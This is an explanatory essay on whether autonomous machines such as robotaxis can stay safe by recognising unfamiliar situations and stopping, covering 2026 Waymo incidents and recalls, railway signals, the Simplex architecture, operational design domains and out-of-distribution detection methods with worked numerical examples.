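# Recognizing novelty and stopping when uncertain as a substitute for understanding

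## The strategy and the argument for it

An automated system that meets a situation its makers did not prepare it for can stay safe in two ways. It can work out what is happening and choose a sensible action, as a competent person would, or it can recognize that the situation is unfamiliar, stop, and wait for someone who knows what to do. Stopping requires much less capability than reasoning. Railways and aircraft have used versions of this strategy for decades, and robotaxi companies use it in city traffic. How far it can replace reasoning is still an open question.

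On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers held up northbound traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco to clear debris. They used a traffic break, in which patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, and nobody is supposed to pass. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up to the held traffic. Video from another vehicle shows it edging toward an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitating, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the line. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the CHP later confirmed several officers had used their vehicles to keep the car from passing.

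Either reasoning or stopping would have kept the car behind the officer. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes his first traffic break, soon after he moved to California. He had never heard of one and was confused, but he inferred that an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed, so he slowed down and stayed behind. Stopping would have required only that the car detect that this was not ordinary traffic and follow a standing rule to hold its position in such cases. The footage doesn't show whether the car hesitated because it had detected something unusual or because it was routinely planning around a gap that might close.

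The day before, three Waymos had driven into a construction area closed to vehicles. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways that month, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

### The terms

Understanding, in this debate, is the ability to work out from general knowledge what is happening in a new situation and what each available action would lead to. Hogan showed this ability behind the patrol cars. Novelty is any difference between the present situation and those a system's makers trained or designed it for. Most novelty is harmless, such as a new coat of paint on a house on a postman's round. Novelty matters for safety only when it changes what one ought to do, as a new dog in the garden would for the postman.

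Machine-learning researchers use a narrower term, the out-of-distribution (OOD) input, for an input that comes from a different source than the data a model was trained on. A coin sorter set up for euros gets an OOD input when someone drops in a Canadian quarter. The field has no agreed precise definition, as *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out, and the paper distinguishes several cases. Suppose a model learns to map inputs x to answers y. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation of answers to inputs, p(y | x), doesn't. The paper's example is a delivery drone flying at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Under concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, for instance because something the model does not observe has changed. The traffic break involves some of both. Patrol cars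 zigzagging across a freeway look odd, but the gap beside them looks much like any other gap and differs only in its meaning. That is awkward for the strategy because, according to the paper, the usual methods for scoring a model's uncertainty generally apply only to covariate shift.

Uncertainty can come from noise or from ignorance. Someone who has rolled a die ten thousand times still cannot predict the next roll, and more practice will not help. Someone looking for the station in a strange town lacks knowledge that a map would provide. Sinha and colleagues call uncertainty from ignorance epistemic, and they note that even when conditions have not changed, a model can be unreliable on inputs so rare that the training data hardly covered them. Only ignorance is a good reason to call for help. A driver who cannot tell whether a cyclist will turn left should leave more room, since a colleague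 would not know either.

Abstention means declining to answer or act, and accepting some loss, instead of risking an error. A pupil abstains by leaving a question blank when the examiner deducts marks for wrong answers. A fallback is what a system does once it judges that it cannot carry on normally. Traffic lights, for example, switch to flashing when their controller detects a fault. The two are hard to separate for anything that moves. Software that labels photographs can abstain by returning nothing, but Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot must always choose some action. A robot arm in a kitchen can leave an unfamiliar object alone, but a drone over a street has to land somewhere or keep flying, so its abstention is only as good as its fallback.

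### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the strategy runs like this:

1. A machine can notice dangerous novelty without understanding it.
2. Halts are rare enough, or cheap enough, to be worth their cost.
3. Help arrives in time and can resolve the case.
4. The stopped state is safe for the machine and for everyone else.

Conclusion: a machine can be safe in unfamiliar situations, and still worth running, without being able to understand them.

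All four premises have to hold in the same place at the same time, and they fail in quite different ways.

The detector is the component that scores how unfamiliar or uncertain an input is. If it fails to flag dangerous novelty, which engineers call a miss, the machine carries on as if the scene were ordinary, and good brakes or a good helpline make no difference. The drives into closed construction zones look like misses, though an outsider cannot tell whether the detector raised no flag or the planning software overrode one.

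If halts are too frequent or too disruptive, the machine is safe but useless. Passengers give up on a machine that keeps stopping on false alarms, which are flags raised in situations it would have handled. Its operator is then constantly tempted to raise the threshold for a flag, which prevents some false alarms but also turns some warranted flags into misses. Premises 1 and 2 therefore conflict, because changing the threshold to support one weakens the other. How often a machine halts also depends on where it works, and expansion takes it to new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars, which operate in a growing number of US cities, currently 15, keep meeting situations they are not prepared for.

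Help can fail because it comes late or because the helper knows too little. Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a vehicle that still drives itself. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, says that Waymo's cars stopped and gridlocked San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 because they were waiting to hear from their remote operators. A helpdesk staffed for scattered, unrelated questions is most overloaded when one cause stops much of the fleet.

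The premise easiest to take for granted is that a stopped vehicle is safe. Engineers call the stable, stopped state that a vehicle falls back to its "minimal risk condition". In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out that this concept assumes less motion means less risk. That is true only where the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In November 2026 a Waymo stopped on urban rail tracks in San Diego just as the gates came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through the gate. Nobody was hurt, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, and the transit operator opened an investigation into why the car had stopped there, so the stop may not have been a fallback. Even so, a place where a car can stand harmlessly for ten seconds can be deadly after a minute. In such places,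 the safety of a stop depends on how soon help comes.

### Railway signals and the Simplex architecture

The best argument for the strategy comes from engineering practice, where the oldest example is the railway track circuit. A battery sends a weak current through the two rails of a section of line, and at the far end the current holds a relay closed. The signal can show clear only while the relay stays closed. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay, which opens and sets the signal to danger. A broken rail, a flat battery or a cut wire will usually have the same effect.

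The relay responds in the same way to a train, a stolen cable and a landslip that has snapped the rail, because the designers made permission to proceed depend on a continuous supply of energy that almost any disturbance cuts off. They therefore did not have to list everything that can go wrong on the line. They also protected trains that have stopped. A train waiting at a red signal occupies its own section, so the signal behind it is red too and the next train also stops. Premise 4 holds on a railway because engineers designed the track that way. The arrangement has known gaps. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so the current keeps flowing when it should stop and an occupied section may read as clear. Few disturbances cause this kind of miss.

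Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a comparable pattern for software in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and logic that switches to the simple one when safety requires it. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, writes that the system combines the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

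Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Engineers have proved that bubble sort, a slow method, is correct, but have failed to prove anything about a much faster one. They run the two in separate virtual machines. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the fast program exceeds a time limit or gives a wrong answer, bubble sort's result is used instead. The final output is therefore correct whatever is used as the fast sorter, including, Sha notes, a human being. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

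With physical machines, one often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct, so Sha checks a weaker condition, that the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. Let R be the set of states in which the simple controller can do this. When the machine is in state s and the complex controller proposes command u, a monitor predicts the next state, f(s, u), and allows the command only if f(s, u) is in R. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and, by the definition of R, keeps the machine in R. So a machine that starts in R stays there whatever the complex controller proposes, provided that the prediction is right and the switch happens in time.

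Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is elaborate, but its secondary controller is based on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary one can handle. According to Air Facts Journal, the flight computers switch to a simplified secondary mode if air data become unreliable, and the pilots control the aircraft directly if all the computers fail or the pilots disconnect them. Because the pilots are already in their seats, this last fallback doesn't depend on help arriving from elsewhere.

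The relay and the monitor each check one measurable condition, a current or a margin of stability, that nearly every relevant hazard affects. Each then responds in a way that is right whatever triggered the response. Neither tests for novelty, and neither needs any understanding while it runs, because engineers applied theirs beforehand when they decided what to measure and what to do about it.

The traffic break shows how much that preparation has to cover. A monitor that guarded only against collisions might well have let the Waymo through, since there was an opening and Hogan grants that these cars are good at not hitting things. To rule out the manoeuvre, R would have to exclude states such as "ahead of an officer who is holding the traffic", which no sensor detects directly. Sinha and colleagues note more generally that many safety filters from control theory assume engineers know the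 system's state and dynamics. They call the certified pairing of monitors with fallbacks in complex systems "a broadly understudied problem".

### Who leans which way

Safety engineers who trust the strategy tend to trust it within limits. Sha holds that unverifiable components, including people, are unavoidable. For example, a patient can press the morphine button on an infusion pump, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. For self-driving cars, a similar approach is to restrict where the car may go, which engineers call its operational design domain. WFTV quotes Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, calling the removal of Waymo's cars from freeways "a good thing." Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving in all its US markets, which was more than California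 required.

Waymo also issued two software recalls, one of which shows why critics doubt that limits and patches will be enough. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, that recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, but the officer was then briefly hidden from view. The car had handled the unusual part, a person overruling the normal rules, but crashed when the situation changed slightly.

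Cummings is the best-known of these critics. Speaking to the Carnegie Council (2021), she used a thermostat to distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated thermostat works from a few clearly defined variables, while an autonomous one would have to guess whether the owner keeps regular hours or is wearing a sweater. She draws the line where uncertainty becomes great enough to have serious consequences, and by that test driving on a city street clearly requires autonomy. In her view no car today is truly self-driving, since remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. IEEE Spectrum's *What self-driving cars tell us about AI risks* attributes the problem to the way driving software statistically guesses the next steering input, much as a chatbot guesses the next word. On the podcast The Deep View, Cummings said that cars have difficulty seeing "the correct representation of the world"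 and that the companies would never solve this.

Some developers are betting that the forecast of "never" is wrong. An article in The Conversation describes a move towards systems that "can reason their way through uncertainty", such as the Alpamayo driving models, and towards a single system, built by the British firm Wayve, that learns to drive directly from experience. These developers share much of Cummings's diagnosis but disagree with her about whether a machine can supply what is missing.

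Sinha, Marco Pavone and their colleagues at Stanford's Autonomous Systems Lab judge the competence of the whole robot, and they regard the uncertainty of any one model as only a first step. If a drone fails to detect a strange breed of bird far off, the error probably does no harm, but failing to detect a nearby tree can cause a crash. A detector that scores only the vision model can't distinguish these errors, so someone has to trace how each one affects the drone's later decisions. They judge the fallback by the same standard. A drone that decides to land because it can no longer trust its object detector still has to avoid landing on a busy road, and it must choose the spot with whatever sensing it has left.

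## Operational design domains as a way to keep novelty out in advance

Operators can spare a machine many hard decisions by choosing where and when it works. A drone that flies only over farmland never has to look for a landing place among traffic. For automated vehicles, these choices make up the operational design domain (ODD). A car that stays within the conditions its makers prepared it for should seldom have to recognize anything as unfamiliar, so much less would depend on premise 1.

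The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE International's standard on levels of driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". The full definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. An ODD can therefore require painted lane markings or rule out roundabouts.

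The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sorts possible operating conditions into three categories. Scenery is whatever stays in place as the car passes, such as road types, junctions, tunnels and temporary roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, smoke and the quality of the radio connection. Dynamic elements are other road users and the car itself.

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, but actual road conditions may differ from it at any moment. Under ISO 34503, as Brettin and colleagues explain, a car that reaches the border of its ODD must either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it must begin the manoeuvre. J3016 is a little looser about sudden changes, letting a system carry on briefly when bad weather sets in or something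 hides the lane lines.

The ODD also lets developers confine their safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, to the listed conditions. But the case is complete only if they can also ensure that the vehicle stays within them, as *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* points out.

### Writing a short ODD and enforcing it

The industry consortium AVSC advises manufacturers to start with the road network, add the constraints that apply within it, and then put the whole into a narrative. An invented ODD for a city robotaxi might read:

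*The service runs on mapped city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, from 5 a.m. to 1 a.m. It does not run in snow, frost or heavy rain. The car has a mobile connection. The road ahead has no standing water deeper than 10 centimetres and no closed lane that is missing from the map, and nobody is directing traffic by hand.*

The operator has to enforce each of these conditions somehow, and the means differ a good deal.

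| Condition | What enforces it | Can the operator check it before the trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped streets, limits up to 35 mph | The map: the route planner has no other streets to choose from | Yes |
| 5 a.m. to 1 a.m. | The clock: dispatch refuses trips that would end too late | Yes |
| No snow, frost or heavy rain | A weather feed, with the car's own sensors as a check | Mostly, though a forecast can be wrong about one street |
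| Mobile connection | A coverage map, then the car's modem | Mostly |
| No deep standing water | Cameras and laser sensors, helped by a map of low-lying roads | No |
| No unmapped lane closure | Cameras and laser sensors, helped by lists of planned roadworks | Only for planned work |
| Nobody directing traffic | Cameras | No |

The speed-limit condition is the strongest in the table. If the planner's map contains no freeways, the car never encounters a freeway traffic break, a mattress in the fast lane or anything else that happens there. The engineers don't have to anticipate these situations or build a car that recognizes them. Opening hours work the same way.

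An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude standing water above a certain depth, but the car can apply that limit only if it can tell how deep the water is, and five centimetres of brown water look much like fifty. Excluding closed lanes likewise works only if the car detects the closure. So an ODD removes the need to notice novelty only where somebody can check the condition in advance.

Engineers disagree about whether events such as roadworks fall inside or outside the operational design domain (ODD). Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, and they place floods, flash ice and roadworks with special signals inside the ODD. Brettin and colleagues use a construction site as their example of an ODD limit. The choice affects the paperwork and perhaps the liability, but the car has to detect the roadworks either way.

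Operators can sometimes turn a condition of this sort into one they check beforehand. California's new rules let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, according to Sierra Daily News. Cars already inside have to leave, and no others may enter. Cars can then avoid a burst water main by checking a map, but only after a person has recognized the emergency and sent out the zone. The zone doesn't help cars that reach the burst main before then.

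### Why the list stays incomplete

Even when an operator could check a condition, somebody has to think of it first. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) drew on several vehicle projects and tried to list what developers should consider. US government guidance at the time named roadway types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience, the "other" category was extensive and included blue stop signs, traffic lights mounted sideways, lanes that change direction with the hour and special traffic rules for hurricane evacuations. Their separate list of things a car might encounter includes funeral processions, endangered species and low-flying aircraft. They also observe that even with a constantly updated map, some vehicle has to be the first to detect a new obstacle.

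They arrange all this along four axes: the ODD, objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults. Developers have to consider combinations across the axes, since a car may have to turn left past a parade in the rain with mud on one camera. If each axis had only 30 entries, there would be 30⁴ = 810,000 combinations, not counting those with two entries from the same axis. Developers must either exclude each combination or show that the car handles it.

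Koopman and Fratrik warn against striking out unlikely situations when defining an operational design domain, because what is unlikely for one car happens often to some car in a large fleet. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that rate, something that happens on one trip in a million happens about every two weeks.

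Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete". They add that getting every item on it right would still not establish safety, because items that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. They do think a narrow operational design domain helps, because it lets a vehicle skip many of the items.

Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that driving a fleet and fixing whatever goes wrong may not fill the gaps in what the system can handle, because surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution. There would then be so many kinds of rare event that together they make up a large share of the danger, even though each one hardly ever occurs.

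The shape of the distribution affects how much danger a fleet can remove by fixing the surprises it meets. Suppose one city has 20 kinds of dangerous surprise, each occurring once in a million miles, and another has 200,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten billion miles. A car in either city meets 20 surprises per million miles, so the two seem equally dangerous at first. Now suppose a fleet drives ten million miles in each city and perfectly fixes whatever it meets. In the first city, it meets every kind about ten times, so almost no danger remains. In the second, it meets about 200 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, so it removes a tenth of one percent of the danger and leaves about 199,800 kinds unfixed.

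Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare events is on real streets. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that it may be so heavy that no company can practically catch enough of these events, partly because the world keeps changing. He also describes dangerous situations made up of familiar things. Any decent training set includes stop signs, poles and pedestrians. A car should stop and then go when a pedestrian is leaning on a stop sign's fixed pole, but if the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. An ordinary ODD contains no condition that distinguishes these two scenes.

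Fixes also do not always work. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place.

Older safety practice is of limited help here. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), industry standards focus on reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have specifically identified, and they assume a human driver will deal with the rest. Without a driver, the car has to handle the unidentified hazards as well.

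### Bounding the risk instead

A defender of ODDs can grant all of this and reply that an ODD need not be complete, as long as the surprises left inside it are rare and mild enough to tolerate. People accept elevators and aircraft without a full list of what might go wrong in them. Koopman himself frames the question this way, though he thinks that robotaxis have not reached that point and could easily take another decade to get there.

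The reply is strongest for conditions that weaken every hazard at once, such as a low speed limit. A car at 35 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it would have at 65, so nearly any collision is less severe, whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. The car also has more time to brake. A speed limit protects in much the same way as the railway relay.

Showing that the remaining risk is low takes many miles, however. To establish with 95 percent confidence that some kind of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one. Waymo's own data covered 170 million driverless miles when the Los Angeles Times reported on it in May. Such a record also applies mainly to the roads and software that produced it. Miles on city streets provide little evidence about safety on freeways, and as a company adds cities, its earlier miles become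 less representative of where its cars drive.

The boundary can also change while the car is driving. Kröger and Brettin describe earlier proposals for a "restricted ODD", a reduced version of the normal one in which a vehicle with impaired abilities can still operate, and for "μ-ODDs" that cover infrequent conditions with more limited capabilities, such as driving more slowly in a freeze. A robotaxi that loses a side radar might keep to quiet streets and avoid left turns across traffic instead of stopping where it is. This works well for faults in the car, since a failed sensor is easy to detect, but it helps less on an unfamiliar road, where the car first has to recognize that it should switch to the stricter limits.

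Brettin and colleagues propose permitting driving only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, even if it loses remote help. In their example, a remote operator guides a car through a construction site that it cannot handle. If the connection fails, the operator can no longer control the car, and its automated system is already outside the conditions it was designed for. Under their proposal, a company could still allow driving through such a site, provided that the software can stop the car safely inside it.

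### The flood and freeway recalls

Two recalls in 2026 involved listed hazards that turned up inside the operational design domain (ODD) of a large fleet. On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car away (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

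The car detected the danger but only slowed down, which is the right response to a puddle but not to a flood. The filing describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads, and gives no deeper cause. Even where premise 1 holds, someone still has to connect the flag to the right action in advance.

Waymo narrowed the operating scope the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and none had to visit a garage because this narrowing was the interim remedy. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

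The freeway recall of 3,871 vehicles began with incidents in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

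According to the filing, the software failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first is a failure of detection. If a car detects the cones but drives into them to avoid, say, a fast truck behind it, its detector works but its planner ranks the dangers wrongly, and better detection would not fix that.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and began to resume it on 25 June, after a software update. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The slowdown is in effect a small, restricted ODD that applies whenever the car detects a possible construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and allow more remote assistance inside construction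 zones.

The remedy failed before the end of the year. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that eleven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and the recall of about 4,500 cars in November. Three entered on 9 November, three days after Waymo had adjusted its operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. None of the three caused a collision or an injury. Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and was still working on a remedy when it announced the new recall, according to The Straits Times.

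Unlike keeping cars off freeways, keeping them away from closures depends on up-to-date information about closures, and a crew can put out cones before a database records the closure.

### What narrowing costs as fleets grow

A blanket restriction takes away a lot of service. ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026) reports that riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami lost all freeway trips during the May pause, including rides to the airport. San Antonio lost all passenger service. In mid-May, about three weeks after the flood, Waymo was driving there again but still not carrying passengers, and a press report quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* calls this the company's longest shutdown.

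Restrictions set in advance also produce false alarms. When a storm warning closes every low-lying road to the fleet, most of those roads will stay passable, and the company loses trips its cars could have made. The alternative is to let the cars judge each road on arrival, which brings back the errors the ODD was meant to avoid. FOX 7 Austin reported that in early May a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the street, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

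Narrowing the domain scales very well technically. Waymo applied the flood restrictions to every affected car on the day of the event, and doing so for ten times as many cars would hardly have been more difficult. Keeping the restrictions accurate takes more work, because each new city has its own drainage, road authorities and habits. The number of surprises also grows. If a fleet doubles its mileage every year, the rate of dangerous surprises per mile has to halve every year to keep their number constant, and new territory raises that rate. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that California enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025. The company has added five cities since May 2026.

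A company that answered each new surprise by giving up the roads or weather where it occurred would therefore withdraw service more and more often as it grew. Whether it could sustain this depends on how common the excluded conditions are. In a dry city, a rule against using flood-prone roads during storms would rarely affect service and could stay in place for years. Staying off freeways means giving up airport trips every day, so the company has a strong reason to send its cars back as soon as it believes they can recognize a closed lane.

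## How a machine detects that an input is unfamiliar

A weather feed can keep a car off flood-prone roads, but the car's own detector has to spot a line of cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute the detector's score for how unfamiliar an input is. Each relies on a property that familiar inputs usually have and unfamiliar ones usually lack, so it fails on the exceptions.

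Suppose a vehicle carries an image classifier trained to tell cars, cyclists and pedestrians apart, and the vehicle approaches a horse. The classifier cannot answer "horse" because it has to divide 100 percent of the probability among its three classes, whatever is in front of the camera. All figures for this classifier are made up for illustration.

### The classifier's own confidence

For each image, the classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into probabilities that add up to one:

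p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)), and likewise for p₂ and p₃.

The simplest detector flags an input when the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for later methods to improve on in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

| Image (illustrative figures) | Logits: car, cyclist, pedestrian | Largest probability | Negative energy |
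|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist | 4, 12, 7 | 0.993 | 12.01 |
| A person wheeling a bicycle | 4, 11, 11 | 0.500 | 11.69 |
| A horse | 0, 8, 3 | 0.993 | 8.01 |

This detector flags the person with the bicycle, who could count as either a cyclist or a pedestrian, but accepts the horse. The horse's logits are all 4 lower than the cyclist's, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are the same. Softmax also exaggerates those differences by exponentiating them, so a lead of 5 becomes odds of about 148 to 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 percent. The method depends on unfamiliar images producing similar logits for several classes, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure.

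The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an image, apart from a scaling constant, as

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

The negative energy, −E, is always close to the largest logit, so a threshold of 10 would flag the horse and pass the other two images. The paper shows that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one of the paper's real pairs, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

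This method assumes that training raises the logits of familiar images more than those of any other images. Training does raise them for familiar images, but it doesn't limit the logits of other images. Liu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the classifier on a large collection of unrelated images, with a penalty whenever a familiar image's energy rose above one margin or an unrelated image's energy fell below another. This fine-tuning helps with the horse only if horses resemble the collected images more than they resemble cyclists. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant disease, includes the method both with and without fine-tuning.

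### Distance from the training examples

Just before the logits, the network represents each image as a long list of numbers, its features. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features normally vary and which of them vary together. The score for an image with features f is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average:

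d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Suppose there are just two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. An ordinary cyclist might differ from the cyclist average by 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second, so d² = 1²/1² + 2²/2² = 2. If the horse differs by 3 and 4, d² = 3²/1² + 4²/2² = 13. Dividing by the normal variation makes a large difference count for less in a feature that normally varies a lot.

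The formula assumes that the images of each class form one bell-shaped cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. But if the training set contains racing cyclists and cargo bikes, with little in between, the cyclist images may form two clouds, with their average in the empty space between them. The formula would then rate an image of a horse that lands near that average as very familiar. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that the classes did not form bell-shaped clouds.

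The alternative from Sun and colleagues makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image. With k = 3, an image of a horse whose three nearest neighbours lie at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.8, while an image of a cyclist with neighbours at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 scores 0.2. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 on a training set of 50,000 small photographs. A larger k keeps one or two unusual training images from making every input near them look familiar.

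Both distances depend on what the network has learned to represent. A network trained to tell cyclists from cars and pedestrians may learn only to detect a human torso above something bulky, which also describes a person on horseback. The features of horse and rider would then lie among those of cyclists, and no measure of distance could separate them. Contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, can make the features more useful. Sun and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, using thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, and found that it cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 29 to 11 percent.

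### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to train several networks for the same job and see whether they agree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. All of them train on the same data, but each starts from different random settings and takes the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction p̄ is the average of the members' predictions, and its disagreement is

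Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Suppose an ensemble has three members and, for the horse, each gives 99 percent to a different class. The average is then a third for each class, and the disagreement is 3.11. For the person wheeling a bicycle, all three members give 50 percent to cyclist and 50 percent to pedestrian. The average is again evenly split, but the disagreement is zero. Disagreement can therefore separate ignorance from noise, which is not possible using the spread of the average alone.

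Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an unfamiliar input if networks trained on the same examples give different answers to inputs unlike those examples, but they may all make the same mistake. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Every network in another ensemble might likewise give a horse with a rider 99 percent for "cyclist".

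### Models of the inputs themselves

A detector can use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns what the training images look like and can assign a probability density p(x) to any image x. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) credits Bishop (1994) with the idea of using −log p(x) as the score, so that the least probable images count as the most unfamiliar. This score can fail because models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs, according to Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

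They attribute this to the background, which dominates the score. They trained a model on the DNA of known bacteria and found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the bacterium is new. In a street scene, most pixels show road, sky and walls. Suppose an image of a cyclist in front of busy shopfronts has a log-likelihood of −1,000, with −900 from the background and −100 from the cyclist. An image of a horse on an empty road might have a log-likelihood of −900, with −700 from the background and −200 from the horse, so it would look more familiar than the image of the cyclist.

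Ren and colleagues cancel the effect of the background by training a second model on randomly corrupted inputs. The corruption destroys the details that make up objects but leaves the general statistics. The score is the first model's log-likelihood minus the second's. If the second model gives the same values for the backgrounds but −220 for the cyclist and −210 for the horse, the cyclist scores −1,000 + 1,120 = 120 and the horse scores −900 + 910 = 10, so the horse now stands out with the lower score. This correction relies on both models assigning the background similar likelihoods. The typicality score instead flags images whose likelihood is unusually far from the training average in either direction, including those that are unusually probable.

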